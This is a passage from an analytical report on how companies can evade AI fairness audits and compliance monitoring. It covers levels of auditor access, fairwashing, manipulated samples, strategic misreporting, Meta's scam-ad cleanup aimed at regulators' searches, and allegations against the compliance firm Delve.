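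*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen audit schemes from fields such as nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential material, whereas outsiders who examined AI systems often had none. The paper called this lack of access "the most significant vulnerability of the current AI audit ecosystem".

Two of their examples are hiring tools. The auditor behind HireVue's 2021 announcement worked from the company's documents and did not test its data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about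 the result. They drew on separate studies of each feature of an audit and concede that the features may work only in combination. For example, access may matter only when the auditor is also independent.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four kinds of access an auditor can have to an AI system. With black-box access, she can send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets her examine its internal workings, such as the numerical weights that training produced. Grey-box access is anything between the two. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data and staff around the system. The table applies these terms to the hiring tool, with invented findings.

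| Access | What an overseer might find | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The combined impact ratio of 0.89 | The 0.33 at site 2 |
| Queries (black-box) | The tool lowers the score of an application when she adds a career break and changes nothing else | A fault that none of her test applications triggers |
| Internal workings (white-box) | The model has learned to infer applicants' sex, though the form never asks for it | A higher cut-off score that the manager set at site 2 |
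| Documents, data and staff (outside-the-box) | The manager's email about the cut-off, and an internal test that found the gap | How the tool behaves now, if the records are old |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She could hold a thousand conversations as a conservative and a thousand as a liberal, find no difference, and still miss a topic on which it panders. With white-box access, she could test whether the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of user. If it doesn't, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike, although methods for reading internal states are imperfect.

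Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, think more highly of queries, which they compare to crash-testing a car. They consider queries the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data or training method can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves. They doubt that an auditor needs more than queries and a realistic set of applicants for a law about outcomes, such as New York's. But queries don't reveal what the developers intended or knew. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", and the company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the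 formula could have asked about it years earlier.

The most useful evidence for site 2 is the log of who applied and who advanced, broken down by site and sex. A union official would need the emails only to find out who was responsible.

### Who has to prove what

Control over the evidence also depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that keeps its starting assumption until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes that the employer complies, the employer gains by handing over as little evidence as possible.

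At site 2, the full records showed a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. If the employer hands over only a third of those records, with 2 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men selected, the impact ratio is still 0.33, but the gap falls to 1.6 standard errors. That is below the usual threshold of about 2, so the auditor has to report that she found no significant difference.

If she presumes non-compliance instead, the employer has to prove that its tool is fair, and withholding records hurts its case. That presumption is hard on small employers, because one with a fair tool and only 40 applicants couldn't prove much either. New York's rule calls for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but, as Cen and Alur point out, does not specify which presumption to test.

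### Fairwashing

To explain a complicated model, a company often fits a simpler one to imitate it, such as a short list of if-then rules, and shows people the simpler model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that the imitation can be much fairer than the original. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they might not be.

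Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.60. The employer looks for a simple rule that mostly agrees with the tool. It finds one that differs only in selecting 8 women the tool rejected and rejecting 4 men the tool selected. The rule selects 38 women and 46 men, so its ratio is 0.83. The employer can now publish the rule and accurately state that it reproduces 94% of the tool's decisions. But because of the 12 decisions that differ, the rule shows a gap of 8 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, while the tool's gap is 20. With groups of equal size, a rule that matches a tool on 90% of decisions could hide a 20-point gap completely.

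Aïvodji and colleagues did this with real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. Their program then searched for short rule lists that both agreed with the model and scored well on fairness. The best one agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, agreement was only 74.8%, but the gap between racial groups was 8 points, compared with 17 for the model.

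They also tried explaining one decision at a time, as a company might for a rejected applicant who complains. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had turned down, they found a rule list that gave her the same result and had no gap among people similar to her, so every one of those women could have received a fair-looking reason. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) later found that such explanations also work for people outside the group they were built for, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

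It is difficult for someone who sees only the explanation. Anyone with the tool's actual decisions could count 30 women and 50 men.

### Audits that a company can manipulate

Those counts help only if the records are genuine and complete. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied the case of a company that chooses which records its auditor receives, while a supervisor with the full data checks whether the sample looks representative. In one US income dataset, the true impact ratio was 0.67. A sample of a tenth of the records could show a ratio as high as 0.95 without failing any of seven statistical tests, and a sample of a fifth could reach 0.84. Large problems were often harder to hide. In an employment dataset with a true ratio of 0.30, the highest ratio an undetected sample reached was 0.37. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors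 control the sample, make it large and keep access to the full data where possible.

Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That is too strong, because it assumes that the auditor and the public get answers from the same system. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company that recognises the auditor's queries and answers those more fairly, and found that it could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. An auditor can guard against this by collecting her own examples with known correct answers, but the company can always beat this check if it knows what she expects. Even when she kept her examples secret, larger audits eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four tests, an easy task of recognising smiles in photographs.

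A company can also change its tool after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) describes a tool that selects four of six people in one group and two of six in another. The company then switches to a tool that selects five from the first group and one from the second. The gap in selection rates doubles from one-third to two-thirds, but everyone the auditor checked gets the same result as before.

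They prove that the gap can always grow by at least (N − B) / s, where N is the number of people whose results the company could flip to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. N includes everyone the company rejected in the favoured group and everyone it selected in the other. For a fair tool with 1,000 applicants in each group, N is 1,000. An auditor who checks 200 people leaves room for a gap of at least 80 percentage points. To leave no room, she would have to check all 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants whose results could be flipped to widen the gap.

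This is a worst case in which the company can change any answer, and the ordinary models in the experiments left less room for manipulation. A gap of 80 points would also be obvious to anyone who saw the selection records afterwards.

All three studies examine what a company could do, and none documents a company doing it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two real disputes over Meta, in which researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had shared and differences in how Facebook's algorithm behaved before and during a study. Those discrepancies don't establish that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

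### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Deep access is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for developers of the most advanced AI systems. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks or months and relies largely on queries. An audit at the third level takes several years and requires white-box access and many subcontractors. Few employers could pay for a third-level audit of a hiring tool, although handing over the site 2 log would cost very little.

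Companies also worry, with some reason, that audits will expose their secrets. Cen and Alur note that the more an auditor can see, the closer she comes to being able to rebuild the system. Casper and colleagues answer that she could run her tests on the company's servers, or work on its premises as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They add that AI developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may leak more than auditors would. But they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to provide remote access that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

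The objection that access helps only experts is harder to answer. A rejected applicant can't inspect a model's weights, so she has to decide whether to trust another summary, this one written by the auditor. Casper and colleagues accept that a poor audit can raise trust on false grounds, and they want auditors to disclose their access and methods. An applicant can understand that an auditor saw only the documents the vendor picked, so disclosure helps her recognise a weak audit more than a strong one.

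Non-experts can also contribute evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. They warn, though, that in some systems people in poorer neighbourhoods tend to complain less.

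Mortgage lending is a difficult case for the third view, because lenders compile their own figures and campaigners still found discrimination in them. Supporters of the view can reply that lenders were required by law to report those figures. If that explains it, outsiders may not need to control every stage of producing the evidence.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead people to expect different things, and researchers can test at least four of them.

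1. **Whether laypeople can read the display.** The case for published monitoring needs a few readers who can spot a fault, while sceptics expect most people to see green and relax. On the third view, reading skill matters little if the company has left the fault off the screen.
2. **Whether its figures stay true.** Supporters of publication count on lawsuits and fines to deter false statements. Sceptics expect accurate figures about the wrong things. People who stress control expect the figures to drift from the facts unless somebody independent can repeat the measurement.
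3. **Whether mandates yield usable evidence.** Supporters think that a common measure and format are enough for comparison. Sceptics predict a pile of compliant paperwork. The third view implies that the result turns on details, such as whether the company picks the auditor and the data, and whether outsiders have a legal right to see more.
4. **What changes conduct.** If factories pollute less once their figures are public, even though nobody checks those figures, the third view is wrong about something important. If they clean up only when the auditor's pay comes from a central pool instead of from the factory, publication deserves less of the credit. Sceptics would expect the paperwork to improve in both cases, so the test has to measure what comes out of the chimney.

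## Whether non-experts can spot a problem on the screen

Human-resources employees and job seekers can often find the group that a biased tool treats worst if the dashboard is designed to reveal it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented records for 10,000 job candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency. An algorithm matched the candidates to vacancies, and 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard to look for unfair treatment. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group, and the human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

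Participants' understanding was much weaker. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was 39.6% after a tutorial and 43.2% after using the dashboard. Participants who felt they understood the measures tended to be those who had encountered them before, not those who scored well.

People can therefore notice a problem without understanding the statistics, which supports the case for published monitoring. But the problems on this dashboard were easy to spot, because the researchers who designed it wanted people to find the three groups that fared worst and put them at the top of the home page. An employer that builds its own dashboard may not want people to find such groups.

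### Faults in plain view

Showing people how a tool works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a formula. Everyone saw the same flats, and everyone who had help saw the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula itself. Its short version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

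The formula badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad price than people who saw only the prediction, and people who saw no prediction gave the lowest prices. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and the result held with 750 others after the researchers scaled prices down to the American average. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout.

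People who build such systems for a living also miss problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model and charts that explained it, and tested whether they would notice six common problems. For one of these, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners in the data to 38, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Only one person noticed that three different labels meant the same kind of employer.

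The data scientists found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of suspicion. The data scientists rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important factors looked the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few said anything was wrong. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

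Knowing the subject was of limited help to reviewers in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025). Most of the business users who reviewed an AI system's data analysis missed that its examination of peak sales ignored the time of year, which is basic knowledge in marketing. None of them named the factors the system should have included but hadn't. Omissions may be especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to think of them.

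In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of those that were off by four points and 29% of those that were off by two.

A catch rate of 44% would be more than enough for the deterrence argument, which needed only three readers who each had a 10% chance of spotting the fault. Three independent readers at 44% would catch 82% of faults, though they would also raise at least one false alarm in about 27% of sound cases. These figures assume that readers miss faults independently, but if a screen draws everyone's attention away from the same fault, a tenth reader will probably miss it too. None of these experiments tested company directors or regulators, who might take more care with a real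 decision or might be busier.

### Trust in a biased tool

An explanation can persuade people by leaving out what they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use the defendant's history of jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored that history.

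They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations. Each explanation matched at least 97% of the model's decisions.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the defendant's history | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
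| An explanation with the history but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the first and last rows is far too wide to be due to chance. The students had even read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

The trick, a form of fairwashing, works because other facts can stand in for race. If two facts always occur together, a rule based on one gives the same answers as a rule based on the other. An explanation can then match every decision the model makes and still omit the reason people would have rejected the model.

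A display can also raise trust without leaving anything out. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommended loans. In one test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Readers of one chart had to infer how much each fact about an applicant had counted. When the researchers added the exact figures, readers understood the model better, saw more bias in it and trusted it less.

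Replacing the biased model with a fair one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Keeping the biased model but giving people a more complicated chart raised trust by 0.20, with almost no change in how well they understood it. On these figures, redesigning the chart raised trust nearly half as much as fixing the model, and it would cost a company much less.

Participants also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, so an employer's successful applicants are probably not the best people to judge its hiring model. Some participants wrongly thought that even the fair model discriminated, just because it listed sex and age among its inputs.

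### Distorted graphs in company reports

A company can print correct figures beside a misleading graph. Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones (1992) examined the 1989 annual reports of 240 large British companies and found that companies were more likely to graph their main results after a good year. About three in ten of the graphs of main results differed materially from the figures, more often exaggerating the trend than understating it.

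Researchers measure this distortion by dividing the percentage change in the picture by the percentage change in the data and subtracting one. Suppose sales rise from £100 million to £110 million, but the vertical axis starts at £50 million. The second bar is then 20% taller than the first, although sales rose by only 10%, so the distortion is 20 / 10 − 1, or 100%.

In a later experiment, Beattie and Jones (2002) concluded that graphs should not be distorted by more than about 10% if they are to avoid misleading people, and that readers with little financial knowledge were most at risk. Arunachalam, Pei and Steinbart (2002) found that badly drawn graphs changed students' choices as well as their impressions.

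A compliance dashboard is more likely to mislead by making a change look small than by exaggerating it. If women's selection rate halves from 4% to 2%, the fall will be barely visible on an axis that runs to 100%. That axis is accurate, and many style guides would recommend it.

### What readers assume somebody has checked

Auditors generally read the graphs in an annual report only to see whether they conflict with the accounts, but many readers probably assume that the auditor approved the graphs. This is a small example of the expectations gap that Power wrote about.

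Brenda Porter (1993) surveyed auditors and the people who rely on them in New Zealand to study the gap between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors do. She attributed 50% of the gap to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the law and professional standards did not require, 34% to unreasonable expectations, and 16% to existing duties that people thought auditors performed badly. On her figures, teaching the public what an audit is would address only about a third of the gap.

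Even that third may be hard to reduce. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) gave German auditors, financial analysts and students either an audit report that explained the auditor's responsibilities or one with only the auditor's opinion. The explanation did not narrow the gap. A line on a vendor's trust page about what its SOC 2 report leaves out may therefore do little to help a customer who has already seen the badge.

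People sometimes ask how a check works. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to assess 13 uses of AI in British policing. One was a bias-auditing dashboard that would show where racial gaps appear in a process such as recruitment. Participants were sceptical, mainly because they couldn't judge whether it would help without knowing how it did the auditing. Some also doubted that numbers without context would explain much.

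Even so, two groups rated the dashboard low risk and two rated it medium risk. Those who chose low risk reasoned that it makes no decisions and offers a chance for reflection and transparency. Nobody suggested that a police force might use it as whitewash.

That silence is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. The groups were short of time, and the researchers relied on worksheets and their own memories because they did not record the conversations. The handout also steered people a little, since it listed reports that "demonstrate progress" to outsiders as an advantage of the dashboard but did not list whitewash as a risk. When the handout on body-worn cameras mentioned that officers can switch them off, participants took up the point. People who can see that a method is vague may still need a prompt to ask who benefits from the vagueness.

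### Designs that help

In the last experiment on flat prices, which had 800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the bad price more than the others did, and seeing the formula no longer made them clearly worse at correcting it. That disadvantage had also disappeared in an earlier experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula or its prediction.

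The second method, writing down expectations before opening the dashboard, suits an outsider better. Only someone who already knows where the problem is can write a warning about it, whereas a union official can write down the selection rates she expects without anyone's permission.

Letting people ask their own questions also seems to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result is close to that for students who saw the real rules. The students could explore the effect of race only because the software supported questions about it.

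BNP Paribas, a French bank, has built this kind of drill-down into a dashboard for staff who approve AI language models. Previously, an engineer ran the tests and brought a summary slide to the meeting, where reviewers could not question the numbers. When one reviewer asked what was behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, somebody had to search a 209-line log for ten responses. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and the old meetings sound like an example.

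With the new dashboard, a reviewer can open any score to see the tests and a sample of the model's answers. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, asked ten people to answer six factual questions about a set of test results using the raw files, and six matching questions using the dashboard. The average time fell from 56 seconds with the raw files to 30 with the dashboard. On a strict count, correct answers rose from 22 to 36 out of 60.

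This is a real improvement, though everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of it. Most participants were research staff, who should find the task easier than compliance officers would. Even so, they got 40% of the answers wrong on a dashboard that respondents to a survey at the bank rated 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness. One weakness was that combining several tests into one score hid how many had been run.

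Warnings about uncertainty are harder to design well. When Verheyden and colleagues tested their hiring dashboard with five people, users overlooked warnings that some groups were too small for reliable results. The designers therefore hid the results for those groups and showed only their names and sizes. This prevents false alarms, but users also can't see how the tool treats the smallest minorities.

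### What people know that the screen leaves out

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a tall picture contained a white face and a Black face, the site's automatic preview often showed the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the cropping tool for bias before launch and found none. Its researchers tested again and in 2021 reported a 4% difference in favour of white people. The company then let users see the whole picture. Users had found the problem with their own photographs, without access to the code or to Twitter's tests.

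Some researchers now organise searches of this kind. For *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users spent three weeks looking for harmful output from AI image generators, and ten people who work on such systems in industry reviewed their reports. The researchers told the users that what counts as harmful could depend on their own experience. Drawing on that experience is a strength when a company's testers all have similar backgrounds. But *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that users often disagree and may rely on folk theories of how a system works.

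The participants in the police workshop knew a lot about what official data omits. They said that arrest records are a poor measure of harm, partly because some communities report fewer crimes than others. They also said that the officers most likely to misbehave may switch their cameras on selectively. Software that reviews footage for misconduct could then find no problems in a force because the worst incidents were never filmed. Jorgensen and colleagues noticed that some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical expertise, whereas police participants with similarly little expertise seemed to need less.

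Personal experience is much less useful when the fault is a difference in rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for interview. It rejects most applicants of either sex, so a woman it rejects learns almost nothing about bias. If five women compare notes and find that the tool rejected them all, they have better evidence, because this would happen to 33% of groups of five at the women's rate and only 8% at the men's. But women who got an interview are less likely to join that conversation. A union can avoid this problem by asking every member who applied, including those who succeeded, and can then compare its count with the employer's page.

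## Whether a firm can keep its display clean while the problem continues

Repeated checks give an overseer more chances to catch a fault, but they also give the monitored organisation time to learn what the overseer checks. It can then keep those areas free of faults and leave the rest as they were. For example, a union that compares its own count with the employer's page has checked only one report. The employer may know what the union counts, and when, by the time it publishes next year's report.

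### Getting a false figure past an auditor

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports one figure twelve times to an auditor who checks only some of the reports. European law requires the largest online platforms to report on content moderation every six months, so the twelve reports represent six years. The figure is a proportion, such as the share of female applicants whom a hiring tool selects, and it drifts slightly at random from one report to the next.

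The company states the proportion and how many people it covers. When the auditor checks a report, she compares the stated figure with the true one and makes an allowance for chance. She flags the report if the two differ by more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the reported proportion and n is the number of people in the report. An honest random sample would miss the true figure by more than this only about one time in twenty.

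Suppose an employer reports that its tool selected 50% of women when it selected 45%. If the tool selected 57% of men, this bias of 0.05 raises the impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.88 and turns the display from red to green. The auditor flags the bias if the report covers 1,000 women, because her limit is then 0.031, but she does not flag it if the report covers 100 women, because her limit rises to 0.098.

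The allowance for sampling error is fair, because an honest sample of 100 misses the true figure by five points or more about a third of the time. But the company chooses the sample size. An employer with 1,000 female applicants can report on only 100 of them, perhaps citing incomplete records for the rest, and so gain room to report a false figure.

Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways of misreporting and ran them against several audit policies. These are the results for an auditor who checks every third report.

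| What the simulated company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to every figure | Caught at the first audit |
| Makes five estimates of the figure and reports the highest | Usually caught at the first audit |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | Caught later on average, if at all |
| Cuts the report from 1,000 people to 100 and adds 0.05 | Never caught |
| Adds 0.05 only in rounds that it knows nobody will audit | Never caught |

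More frequent audits do not help against a company that reduces the number of people each report covers. Under one policy, the auditor began checking every report once she had seen a gap larger than 0.04. She audited eight of the twelve reports and saw a gap of 0.05 each time, but she never flagged it because each report still covered only 100 people.

A minimum sample size works much better. An auditor who also flags any report on fewer than 500 people catches the company at the first audit. But she also flags every honest employer with 200 applicants, and site 2, where 60 women applied, could never pass. Burnat and Davidson suggest that future audit policies could track changes in sample size over time. A report that suddenly shrinks from 1,000 people to 100 is more suspicious than one that has always covered 100.

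An auditor could also combine the rounds, which the benchmark's rule does not do. Chance errors tend to cancel out over several years, so a bias that always favours the company becomes easier to detect. Across four audits of 100 people each, the limit for the average gap falls to 0.049, which a steady bias of 0.05 would just exceed.

A company that knows the audit dates can report truthfully on those dates and add 0.05 to its reported figure on all the others. None of the five audit policies caught this. One policy used random dates, but the company received them in advance, so the randomness made no difference. When the auditor kept the random dates to herself, the company had to either falsify every report or guess when to report truthfully. She caught it in all 30 runs either way.

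That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a company guessing which four of its twelve reports will be audited has only one chance in 495 of getting all four right. A more cautious company would escape detection more often. If it falsified only one of the twelve reports, four secret audits would miss it two times in three, and if it falsified three, they would miss all of them about one time in four. Secrecy is therefore better at limiting how much a company misreports than at stopping misreporting altogether.

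Repeated checks also produce false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose figures contained only sampling error, an auditor who checked four reports wrongly flagged at least one of them in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs. A stricter limit cut this to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then took longer to catch a company that reported the highest of five estimates.

All these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson invented the company, programmed its tactics, and chose the bias and sample sizes so that the tactics could work. Their auditor learns the exact true figure whenever she checks, which few real auditors can expect, and the company faces no penalty for being flagged. The results show which false reports a rule like this would let through, but they are not evidence that any platform or employer has sent one.

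### Cleaner air on monitored days

Some field evidence suggests that people behave differently on days when a monitor is running. Many of the official monitors for particle pollution in the United States operated only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou estimated from satellite data, which also cover the other five days, that pollution around those monitors was about 1.6% lower on monitored days.

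Weekday traffic can't explain the difference, because the six-day monitoring cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. Zou found that the difference came mainly from periods of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings typically ask residents to drive less, so local governments may have helped lower the readings.

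In Zou's account, the air was a little cleaner on monitored days, and the monitor recorded it correctly. Nobody had to falsify a reading, as auditors did for factories in Gujarat, India. The error comes from assuming the air was just as clean on other days.

The effect is small, so the readings still had value despite the published calendar. With a gap of 1.6%, an annual average from one day in six would understate the true average by about 1.3%, which matters mostly to an area just above or below the limit. But a city has only rough control over its air and has to persuade thousands of drivers. A company that runs its own database can control what it records much more precisely.

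### The searches Meta expected

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the large number of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, including adverts for fraudulent investments and celebrity endorsements faked by AI. Officials were checking on Meta by searching its public Ad Library, and Meta's staff knew this. In December 2025, Reuters described what the staff did next, drawing on internal Meta documents. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, republished the Reuters investigation.

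Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would be much more expensive than cleaning up its search results. It could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks, according to the documents. Staff estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion a year at 2024 levels.

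Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often typed to find scams. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking adverts from both the library and the platforms. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such adverts in the final week and none in the last four days. According to Reuters, the teams wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

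The Japanese government noticed the improvement. Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator in the ruling party, told a local outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing, and Meta's memo cited the interview. Japan did not impose the verification rule. It is unclear whether the cleaner search results influenced that decision, since the ministry responsible declined to comment and governments have other reasons not to impose such rules.

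Meta then added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook", for use in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and elsewhere. Staff compiled long lists of keywords for each country to mimic searches regulators might make. The playbook also sets out a timetable for delay. Meta offers voluntary verification about a year before it expects a rule, and asks for time to see how it goes. Six months later it verifies only "new and risky" advertisers. If the government insists on verifying everyone, staff are to ask for an extension.

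Meta also changed the library. Searches now show only active adverts by default, so scams that Meta has already blocked no longer appear. Its systems also recheck every advert that a new search returns and can remove scams that earlier filters missed. Meta therefore polices adverts that turn up in searches more than other adverts.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that removing scam adverts was not misleading. Meta had removed them from all its systems, he said, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said users' reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year.

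Stone is right that the deletions were real. They may have saved some people in Japan from losing their savings to fake endorsements by celebrities whose names officials had searched for. But a regulator's searches can make the fall in scams look much larger than it is. If 10,000 scam adverts are running, the searches on Meta's list return 400 of them, and staff delete those 400, scams fall by only 4%, but a regulator who repeats her usual searches finds none. Reuters doesn't count the scams that the watched searches missed, so the share deleted in Japan could be much higher or lower than 4%.

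The halving of user reports is better evidence in Meta's favor, because users come across scams without searching for them. But the figure is Meta's own, and it is global, so it can't show what happened in Japan.

Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater", which is close to this report's definition of audit theatre. Before the clean-up, searching for a celebrity's name gave a rough idea of how many scams were running. Afterwards, the same search would come back clean whether Meta had removed most scams or only the ones on its list. Meta also seems to have gained some trust. After an industry conference in London in March 2025, a project manager reported that people had rarely criticised the company, whereas at earlier events they had "explicitly and repeatedly shamed" it. Other things may also have improved its reputation.

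A regulator might keep her keywords secret, as Burnat and Davidson's auditor did with her dates. This would work less well, because Meta runs the library and can learn what people type into it, so each new search might surprise the company only once. A random sample of all adverts would be safer, since Meta couldn't prepare for it by cleaning up the results for likely keywords.

Taiwan went further by making the platforms verify all their advertisers and building its own AI system to scan adverts on Meta's platform, so officials no longer depended on the search terms they thought of. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment-scam adverts had fallen by 96% and adverts impersonating people by 94%. Meta tested verification in markets that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore, and found that scam adverts fell by up to 29%. The figures need not conflict, because Taiwan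 measured two kinds of scam after several reforms, while Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone.

Even an accurate count for Taiwan would miss part of the problem. When verification blocked an advert there, Meta's algorithms showed it more often to people in other countries. An internal document from March 2025 said the revenue moved to the remaining countries and the harm would move too. A regulator who watches one country could therefore see a real and dramatic improvement while much of the fraud continued elsewhere.

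### Delve and the ready-made trust page

Meta's Ad Library at least contained real adverts. According to allegations against Delve, a San Francisco start-up, its customers' trust pages described security work that nobody had done.

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software to companies that need security certifications, usually because a large customer has asked for one. It had more than 500 clients in 2025, according to *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*, an announcement by Insight Partners, which led the funding round. The software collects evidence of a client's security controls and can publish a trust page for the client. An independent accounting firm is then supposed to examine the evidence and issue the SOC 2 report.

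According to a client's later account, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of Delve's clients in December 2025 to say that their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and were fraudulent. Some recipients compared notes, and in March 2026 one of them published the results under a pseudonym. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes logging in to the product for the first time and finding a complete trust page ready to publish, before the company had done any of the work.

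The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, along with practice runs at recovering lost data and repairs to known weaknesses. DeepDelver says the company had done none of these, and that when it finished Delve's process, the list was the same and more than half of the measures were still not in place. The software also allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, three ready-made security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which a client could accept with a click.

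DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without doing independent work. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a claim that the conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. In many SOC 2 audits, the auditor tests whether controls worked over several months, so she can't reach a conclusion before those months are over. The paper also describes a claim that reports marked controls as effective even though evidence was missing, for example on who had access to the systems. According to Analytics Drift, a technology newsletter, 493 of 494 reports were allegedly 99.8% identical.

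DeepDelver recalls Delve's staff saying that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. A high pass rate is not suspicious in itself, because companies often wait until they are ready to be audited. But if every client passes, a pass is informative only to the extent that unsound companies don't get audited.

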